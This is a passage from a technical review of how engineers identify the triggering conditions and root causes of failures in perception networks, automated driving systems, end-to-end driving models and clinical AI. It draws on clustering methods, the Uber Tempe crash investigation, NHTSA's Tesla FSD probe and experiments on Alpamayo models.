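| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | Not tested | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | Not tested | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

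(The paper gives the gaze network 16 clusters in one place and 15 in another.)

The check for plausible causes used simulated images, because the simulator records details such as the angle of the head. The researchers listed parameter values at which they expected errors, including the borders between gaze directions. A cluster passed if one of the listed parameters varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failed images, and if that parameter's average in the cluster was close to an expected value. Of the 46 clusters, 36 passed.

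This test is lenient. For gaze angle, "close" meant within a quarter of the 45° between neighbouring borders, so half of all possible angles qualify. The test also compares failed images only with other failed images.

Some of the clusters that did not pass are more interesting as discoveries. The faces in the two clusters from the head-position network showed white teeth, which the researchers had not listed as an expected cause. Teeth were not visible in the training images and stood out in greyscale.

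Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but only 0.30 to 2.08 points more than the better alternative. For facial landmarks, retraining on randomly drawn images raised accuracy by 28.84 points, compared with 30.24 for HUDD. The new images for that network showed two computer-generated faces that were absent from its training data, so almost any selection of them would have helped. HUDD also chose images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers measured the improvement on that same test set, so the gain on other images could be smaller.

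### Turning a cluster into a rule

An engineer who looks at a cluster may notice that every face is turned to the left but overlook that the light also comes from one side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, therefore use a simulator to describe the trigger in numbers. Their method, SEDE, starts with a HUDD cluster of real photographs and runs three searches:

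1. It generates varied simulated faces whose heatmaps place them in the cluster.
2. For each of these, it looks for a similar face that the network gets wrong.
3. For each wrong one, it looks for the most similar face that the network gets right.

A rule-learning program then compares the simulator settings of the images the network got wrong with those of the images it got right. It might find that the network fails when the head is turned by more than about 50°.

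The researchers tested SEDE on two head-position networks and one landmark network, which together had 31 clusters. They dropped five clusters because the simulator could not produce suitable images for them. In one of these, the trigger may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. For each remaining cluster, they generated 500 new images that fitted its rule. For 25 of the 26 clusters, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random simulated ones. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 6.2% on images that fitted one rule, but only to 79.8% on images that fitted another.

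A rule that predicts errors on new images is better evidence than a resemblance among old ones, but it can still contain conditions that have no effect. The rule learner leaves out settings shared by the images the network gets wrong and the ones it gets right, and SEDE adds these settings back by recording each one's range among the wrong images. If all the wrong images happened to show people looking upwards, the rule would include looking upwards even if it made no difference.

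SEDE also generates images from the rules for retraining. The researchers measured the results on real photographs:

| Network | Before | After random images | After HUDD | After SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head position, simpler simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head position, more detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

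SEDE did best each time, while HUDD made two of the networks worse. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that random images from the simpler simulator rarely contained the triggers, so HUDD had few useful ones to choose from. The size of the gains is less certain than the ranking because, for every method, the researchers retrained three times and kept the network that scored best on the test photographs, which inflates all the scores. The head-position photographs also came from only two people, one for training and one for testing.

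### What the clusters measure

According to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), heatmaps let HUDD group images by a characteristic that "actually caused" the wrong result. A later comparison casts doubt on this advantage. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues tried 99 ways of clustering failed images. They had introduced the causes of failure, for example by blurring images, so they knew which images belonged together.

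With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes. The best single method described each image with a general-purpose network trained on everyday photographs instead of using heatmaps. That network contains no information about the one that failed, so the clusters reflect how the images look. This works well when the cause is visible and absent from other images, as with blur, but Attaoui and colleagues caution that errors with natural causes may behave differently.

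Heatmaps can also leave out a cause. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from the eyelid and −1.5 from a shadow, for a total of 0.5. Because the formula ignores negative weights, it assigns all the relevance to the eyelid and none to the shadow. Removing the shadow would raise the total to 2. If that neuron supported the correct answer, the shadow could be the reason the network got the image wrong.

A cluster of failed images may mislead an engineer who has not checked the images the network got right, even if all the failures in it share a feature. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 test images, and 80 of those failures show drivers with glasses. If 720 of the 900 correct images also show glasses, the network fails on 80 of 800 images with glasses and 20 of 200 without. The failure rate is 10% in both groups, so these counts don't suggest that glasses are the trigger. Even if the rates differed,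 a confounder such as light reflecting off the windscreen could be responsible.

Clustering can also only group errors that have already occurred. A condition that affects one image in 10,000 has about a 75% chance of not appearing in any of the 2,825 test images for head position. If it appeared once, HUDD would probably merge that image into a larger cluster with a different cause. Engineers have to produce new failures to find such triggers.

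### Searching for new failures with language models

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) uses language models for this search. It tests a simulated robot that has a laser scanner and learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

The method runs on one laptop and starts with a language model that writes room layouts, each with a short description. A second model criticises the layouts, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each revised layout 50 times. If the robot completes the task in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times in total or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout next. Otherwise, it writes one that differs from its recent layouts.

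The paper defines a triggering condition mathematically. Let θ be a layout and g(t) the robot's safety margin at time t, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required distance. Then θ is a triggering condition if

g(t) < 0 for some t between 0 and T,

where T is the end of the run. This makes the entire layout the trigger, whereas ISO 21448 means a specific condition within a scenario. The robot also chooses its actions partly at random, so the same layout can be a trigger in one run and not in the next.

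Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from the language models with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed 82.0% of runs in random layouts with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% in those with five to ten. It completed a smaller share of runs and had more collisions in the language models' layouts. But the language models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Comparing their layouts with random ones that always used the maximum would show whether the arrangement of objects mattered or only their number.

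To name the triggers, the researchers look for common themes in the language model's descriptions of layouts that went badly. The two worst both had a "dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point", and the paper lists this as a triggering condition. But one of these layouts is a revision of the other, so they are hardly independent examples. According to its description, the revision has fewer obstacles near the start:

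| | Original layout | Revised layout |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 50 runs | 144 | 89 |
| Runs that timed out | 2 | 15 |
| Average steps per run | 2,674 | 3,802 |

If crowding near the start had caused the timeouts, thinning it out should have reduced them. Crowding may explain the collisions, but something else in the layout probably trapped the robot. The descriptions cannot confirm this, because they record the language model's plan for the layout. Hodge and colleagues did not keep logs of the robot's actions because they took up too much disk space, but plan to use them in future.

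They also describe SERA, another language-model tool, which looks for patterns in a system's record of failures and retrieves matching scenarios from a database. Another tool turns a written description of the operational design domain into scenarios for the CARLA simulator, sometimes with manual corrections.

### Deriving candidates from an ontology

*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes a software tool that generates triggering conditions automatically, without starting from failures. The tool uses an ontology (a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them) that connects driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres.

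For example, an engineer might record that a camera network has trouble with low contrast, and that fog, a low sun and dark clothing at night all reduce contrast. A tool could then propose each of these as a trigger, including ones that have never caused an error in testing. It could not propose white teeth unless somebody had entered them. The proposals depend on how accurate the recorded relations are, so engineers still have to test them.

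### From a cluster to a demonstrated cause

Suppose a cluster of failed images suggests that a shadow across the driver's face triggers errors. The easiest check is to see how often such shadows appear in the images that the network got right. If they are just as common there, the engineer can look for another explanation.

The engineer's interpretation of the cluster also needs checking. Attaoui and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which five random images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause correctly. A stricter study would include decoy clusters of randomly chosen failures. If people confidently named a shared feature in those too, their explanations of the real clusters would be less credible.

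An intervention provides the most direct evidence. In a simulator, the engineer can generate pairs of images that are identical except for the shadow. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, the network fails only on the image with the shadow in 90 pairs and only on the image without it in 15. The shadow then raises the error rate by (90 − 15) / 500, or 15 percentage points. SEDE produces similar pairs, each with one image the network gets wrong and one it gets right, but the two images can differ in several settings at once. The engineer should also recreate the failed images without the shadow. If the network still fails on most of them, the shadow is a real trigger but does not explain this cluster. Photographs of people in a parked car, with a lamp to cast the shadow, would show whether the effect exists outside the simulator.

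These checks establish the trigger, but finding the root cause requires an experiment on the training data. Developers could train one set of networks with extra images of shadowed faces and another with the same number of extra images without shadows, then compare them on new shadowed faces. If the first set makes clearly fewer errors, missing data was at least part of the root cause. If both sets fail equally often, the camera may not capture enough detail in the shadow, and the car may need infrared lighting or a different sensor.

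## Accident investigations: the 2018 Tempe crash and later cases

An engineer who suspects that a shadow causes errors can add it to an image and run the network again, but crash investigators have only a single event and whatever the car recorded. Some of the factors they find, such as a driver watching television, were not part of the network's input.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact,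 when the car was about 350 feet away.

### From detection to impact

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the class to assign it a likely goal. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, or tracking history, and changed the car's plan if the two paths crossed.

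The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
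|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
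| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

By 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified the woman as a vehicle for long enough to build a record of her movement. But it also assigned her a vehicle's goal, so it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was walking across. Each later change of class erased the record, and the software switched between wrongly predicting that she would stay still and wrongly predicting that she would move along the lane.

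Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, because Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during this second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which in Tempe it could not.

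The operator looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each rule mattered. Under Uber's limits, full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. The car would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before stopping, for a total of 42 metres. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash would have left just enough room to stop.

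At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster braking build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The one-second pause therefore made little difference by itself. The wrong predictions and the limit on how quickly the brakes could come on mattered far more.

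The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because Uber's radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, varying the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the standard car avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

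### Where the findings fit the chain

Much of this sequence fits the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448:

| Link | Finding in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
| Insufficiency of specification | No crossing goal for such a person; loss of tracking history when the class changes; no hard braking merely to soften an impact |
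| Insufficiency of performance | Unstable classification |
| Output insufficiency | Wrong classes and wrong predicted paths |
| Hazardous behaviour | Driving towards her at about 44 mph without braking for her |

The classification problem is the hardest to categorise. In one passage, the NTSB attributes it to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers. That would make it an insufficiency of specification. But the NTSB also says that the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them a goal. On this account, the unstable classification is an insufficiency of performance. The NTSB does not trace it further, for instance to a lack of training images of people with bicycles.

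It is unclear which details of the Tempe scene were part of the triggering condition. Darkness is a candidate, although radar and laser scanners do not need daylight, and streetlights lit the road well enough for an attentive driver to see the pedestrian. The bicycle may have caused the classifier to mislabel her, but one crossing is not enough evidence to establish that.

The software's weaknesses were harmful in combination. Unstable classes would have mattered less if the software had kept the tracking history, and a wrong class did not always lead to a wrong path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software still classified the woman as a bicyclist but correctly placed her in the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised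 her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This shows that the changes address this crash, but because Uber already knew what had gone wrong, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

The trigger, a jaywalking pedestrian, was common and known to Uber. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its software specification did not cover jaywalking.

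Past incidents would not have revealed the gap. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and in none of the 37 did a test car hit a pedestrian.

### The operator and the company

Only two of the NTSB's 19 findings concern specific weaknesses in Uber's driving software. Eight concern the operator and Uber's supervision of its tests, and three concern regulators.

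The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. ISO 21448 covers some of this, because its scope includes foreseeable misuse as well as functional insufficiencies. The misuse was certainly foreseeable, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

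The circumstances behind the operator's inattention are harder to fit into the root-cause model, because none of them is a condition of the driving scenario or a weakness in the car's function. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in that field.

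Human and organizational failures dominate the official explanation of the Tempe crash. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, quotes the NTSB's statement that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Among the contributing factors, the NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails.

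### The systems-theoretic objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has long criticised explanations of accidents as chains of events. In Appicharla's summary of her argument, treating events and errors as causes is limiting and tends towards blame, so analysts should ask why those events and errors occurred. In Tempe, a chain that begins with a jaywalker and an unstable classifier does not explain why Uber tolerated either the classifier or a distracted operator.

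Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such reasons before an accident. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as modelling a system's controllers, sensors and actuators together with its human operators and surroundings. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, work out how each could arise, and derive constraints that would prevent it. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful in the circumstances, mistimed, or too long or too brief.

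The method was not part of the NTSB's investigation, but its categories suit the findings:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | What the controller lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake for the woman | A lasting record of her movement |
| Operator | Took over too late | Attention to the road, and an early warning |
| Uber's supervisors | Did not stop the phone use | Regular review of the recordings |
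| State of Arizona | Allowed the tests without reviewing their safety | An application process |

The first two rows depend on each other. Uber's software left emergencies to the operator, but the better such software drives, the less closely people watch it, so an improvement in ordinary driving can weaken the safeguard for emergencies. A chain does not easily capture this dependence, and would leave it out entirely if it gave the operator a fixed probability of intervening.

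STPA also has limits. "Did not brake" accurately describes the software's unsafe action, but it does not explain why the classes kept changing or show how often a detector would produce such a sequence. Answering those questions requires the insufficiencies, triggers and error rates of the ISO model. Appicharla also reports that some researchers object to concentrating on management at the expense of front-line errors.

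Both kinds of analysis are prone to hindsight bias, which leads people who know the outcome to overestimate what others could have foreseen. Appicharla thinks Leveson gives this bias too much weight. Either way, hindsight bias is a weak defence of Uber, because the training against jaywalkers and the dismissals for phone use happened before the crash.

One reply to Leveson's objection is to use the two approaches together. Abbaspour and colleagues consider STPA suitable for both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. In their example of hands-off driving, they use a cause tree, which traces a hazard back to root causes and connects these to triggering events and driving situations. Each path through the tree can then have its own test target. Engineers could use STPA to list the unsafe actions of the car, its operator and the company, then attach a cause tree wherever a network's output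 is involved. For Tempe, the tree would cover the first row of the table, and the wider STPA analysis would cover the other three.

This division of labour is sensible, but analysts have rarely done the wider part. According to a study of automated-vehicle accidents cited by Appicharla, forward-looking analyses have not yet considered risks across the whole system of companies, regulators and users.

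### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a system in cars that the public already drives. It steers and brakes by itself but requires an attentive driver. In October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating four FSD crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

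By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists glare and "airborne obscurants", which would include dust and fog, as suspected conditions. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

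In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Two insufficiencies therefore appear to act together. Glare or dust degrades the camera's view, so the perception system misses a vehicle, and the monitor that should detect the degradation also fails. NHTSA's formal description of the problem covers only the monitor. A better monitor could fix the problem as described without improving the car's view of the road. Its warning would have to give the driver time to act, unlike the alarm in Uber's car, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

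Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

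The nine crashes cannot show how much glare or dust raises the risk, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility. They resemble a cluster of images that a network got wrong, with no images it got right for comparison. A causal estimate would need the miles FSD drove in glare and in clear conditions, and the number of crashes in each. The crash count is also uncertain, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels kept the company from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA suspects under-reporting.

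NHTSA opened the next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, in a second document of the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and adds six recent incidents that may be related. According to Transport Topics, it could be the basis for a recall.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported that the 24-part request covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar works in glare and dust, so its removal is a plausible root cause, but NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Comparing crash rates before and after the removal would not isolate its effect, because Tesla introduced the monitoring software at the same time.

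Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one of them to 23 September. The investigation was still under way in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described another crash. On 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that anything had impaired the cameras. If the driver's account is right, the crash may be more like the one in Tempe, where the operator was inattentive, than the glare cases.

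### Reviewing failures of clinical AI

Hospitals face a similar problem when an AI system gives a doctor bad advice. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, proposed a review modelled on the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers classify each event in four steps:

Trigger → Mechanism → Clinical pathway → Corrective action.

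The trigger is the condition that exposed a weakness. The mechanism is how the AI, or the work organised around it, produced a risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy the reviewers assign.

One of the five test cases concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week and which can kill if taken daily. The fictional patient's records gave a dose of 10 mg but no schedule, and her pill bottle said "daily". A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended a refill of 10 mg a day with routine monitoring.

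| Step | Methotrexate case | Closest term in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a wrong label on the bottle | Triggering condition |
| Mechanism | The model relied on the label and missed a well-known danger | Functional insufficiency and output insufficiency |
| Clinical pathway | A dangerous recommendation that a doctor might accept | Hazardous behaviour |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of the dosing schedule; review by a pharmacist | None, since the ISO chain describes causes only |

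The scheme has no separate step for the root cause, though some evidence of it was available in this case. The model's instructions required it to name any missing information its advice depended on, but it did not mention the missing schedule. The specification covered the situation, so this was an insufficiency of performance. The proposed remedies catch the error after the model has made it, so a hospital can use them without access to the model's training.

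Mui and colleagues also want reviewers to examine the whole path from the patient's data through the screen and the user's interpretation to the hospital's controls, rather than choose between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. This includes organisational causes, which the ISO chain leaves out. Reviewers record missing logs or an unknown model version as a weakness in its own right, and Tesla's incomplete crash data would count as one.

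Two clinicians classified the five cases and agreed on all 20 entries. Both had helped write the proposal, so outsiders might agree less often. The four entries for each case also depend on each other. If only the five cases count as independent, complete agreement is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 55%. The cases were prompts written for this exercise, and Mui and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real events in several hospitals.

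Some of the triggers also mostly restate the task. In another case, the model recommended an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens the blood thinner warfarin, and the recorded trigger is the choice of an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin. Reviewers could find out which detail mattered by changing the patient's age or the wording of the request and running each altered prompt many times. They would need the original prompt and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have replaced before the review begins.

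## End-to-end driving models

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path for the pedestrian at every step. Some newer driving systems leave no such record because they use end-to-end models, in which jointly trained networks turn camera images into a planned path without listing detected objects. After a crash, engineers would have the images and the path, but they could not look up whether the system had missed a pedestrian.

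### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model combines a network that processes images and text with a decoder that produces actions. Most of the research below concerns Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of such models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. It then outputs a waypoint for every tenth of a second of the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA argues that the explanation makes safety checks possible while the car is driving.

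The part that plans the path learns from recorded driving. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the training procedure mixes a recorded sequence of accelerations and curvatures, a, with random noise ε,

z = (1 − t)ε + ta,

where t lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded action. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a plan. This part of the training never scores the network on whether it detected an object.

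### Noise limits for each driving scenario

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested how well Alpamayo-R1 performs on degraded images in different driving scenarios in *When and How Severely* (2026). They altered each of 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways: random noise at four strengths (standard deviation σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog. Their earlier paper on the same data, *Lost in Fog* (2026), equates σ = 10 with ordinary sensor noise and σ = 70 with the severe noise of a camera amplifying a very dark scene.

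A plan's error is the average distance between its waypoints and the path the car drove. A scenario's noise threshold is the highest tested σ at which the mean error stays less than 15% above the mean error on clean images. For all clips together, the threshold is σ = 50.

Severity was measured as the distance between the paths planned from altered and clean images, for the 5,443 of 15,968 cases in which the alteration changed the wording of the explanation. The distances fell into six overlapping groups, and the two with the highest means, 76 and 124 metres, count as severe. Each distance combines all 64 waypoints, so 76 metres corresponds to a typical displacement of 76 / √64 = 9.5 metres per waypoint.

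| Scenario | Clips | Error on clean images | Noise threshold (95% interval) | Severe share of changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
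| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 would be needlessly strict for four scenarios and perhaps too lenient for nudging right, where the car steers slightly around something. They suggest that traffic lights stand out even in a noisy image, while nudging requires knowing where the lane boundary is to within centimetres.

Passing and stop signals have the same threshold, but severe changes are more than three times as common at stop signals. An operational design domain that listed only thresholds would not show this difference. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore want it to record both the threshold and the share of severe changes for each scenario. A scenario would pass only if the noise and the severe share both stayed within their limits. They leave the limit on the severe share for others to set.

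The case for two numbers is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. Every interval in the table reaches 70, and the clips in the seven scenarios together miss the 15% limit at that noise level by only 5 millimetres. The limit is also relative, so it allows 0.37 metres of extra error at stop signals, where the model was already inaccurate, but only 0.20 metres in lane keeping. In *Lost in Fog*, the error at stop signals rose by up to 0.36 metres, so the threshold for stop signals is high partly because the model's initial error there was high.

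The two researchers also suggest that failures at stop signals are rare but large. Their counts support the claim that these failures are large, but not that they are rare. The explanation changed about as often in the altered stop-signal cases (25%) as in the lane-keeping cases (26%), but severe changes affected about 2.9% of all altered stop-signal cases, compared with 0.8% for lane keeping. None of these figures is a crash rate, because the model never controlled a car in the experiment.

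The researchers set the triggering condition themselves, as an intervention, so it is easy to identify. The insufficiency is harder to locate because the path would look the same whether noise kept the network from detecting a traffic light or the network detected the light and still planned badly.

### A visible obstacle and too little braking

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, separated these possibilities for Alpamayo-1.5, a later version. In the CARLA simulator, they built pairs of scenes with the same location, rendering and record of the car's own motion. Only one scene in each pair has a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, so a systematic difference between the plans must come from the obstacle. They drew six plans for each scene. The car would enter the space the obstacle occupied in 58.1% of plans at one set of six locations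 and 65.0% at another.

They then tested three possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no information about the obstacle | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal image representation | The classifier separates scenes with and without an obstacle almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998) |
| The model cannot plan a safe stop | Supply the obstacle's exact position while the model generates the path | Plans that enter the obstacle fall from 58.1% to 14.5% |
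| The obstacle has too little influence on the plan | Remove one input at a time on 120 recorded clips | Removing the car's motion history shifts the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras |

"Perceives" in the paper's title means only that a classifier can recover the obstacle from the model's internal values, which does not show that the model uses this information. The obstacle had some effect, since most plans at 8 metres had the car braking almost to a stop, but too late.

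The test with the exact position works by changing the small steps in which the model forms a plan:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − η∇E(xₖ).

xₖ is the partly formed plan, and v(xₖ) is the direction the model would normally follow. E is a penalty that grows as the plan runs past a safe stopping point, and η sets the correction's strength. The correction does not change the network's weights. At the first set of locations, all the remaining failures occurred at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop. The path generator could therefore produce safe braking, but the model's own inputs did not trigger it.

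The problem persisted when the model could replan as it approached. Cercola and colleagues used a second simulator, which reconstructs scenes from real drives, and made a vehicle from the recording stop in front of the car. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed down but still hit the vehicle in 13, compared with none when the correction was switched on.

Alpamayo does not always fail this way. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran the same model in CARLA, and it stopped for a pedestrian or a stopped car in every undisturbed run of their obstacle test. They had only four runs per condition, but the contrast suggests that the outcome depends on details such as speed and the distance at which the obstacle appears. Other driving models may share the weakness. Cercola and colleagues found that Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes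 whether or not the obstacle was there.

### Why recorded driving hides the failure

Human drivers usually brake early, so recordings contain few moments when a car is still moving fast towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. Cercola and colleagues found 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead in the car's corridor. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that required no braking, and only 2.5% of the model's plans entered the space they occupied.

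Even when a recording contains a real obstacle, the driver has often already begun to slow down, and the model receives this slowing as part of the car's motion history. If the model continues the trend, its plan will match the recording and have a low error, whether or not it detects the obstacle in the images. The driver's reaction is a confounder because it affects both the model's input and the path treated as correct. Removing the obstacle in simulation while keeping the history fixed breaks this link.

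The same shortcut would also work in training, so the recorded data is a plausible root cause. Another candidate is the design decision to give the model its motion history as input. Cercola and colleagues did not retrain the model, so their experiment cannot show which is the root cause. It does locate the insufficiency more precisely than the noise experiment, between the internal representation of the obstacle and the generation of the path.

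The triggering condition can still be described as a stationary obstacle that the car approaches at speed. Unlike rain or glare, it does not degrade the image, so engineers who searched only weather and lighting conditions would miss it. The car's recent speed, which is part of the trigger, also results from the model's earlier plans.

### Intermediate errors that engineers can still observe

The written explanation is the closest substitute for a list of detected objects. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations and judged a third of them unreliable, usually because the images did not support what the text described. The planned path contradicted the text in 26 of the 100 reliable explanations. Seven of those paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their explanation. A monitor that compares text and path can therefore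 catch some dangerous plans, but it will miss an unsafe plan that matches its explanation.

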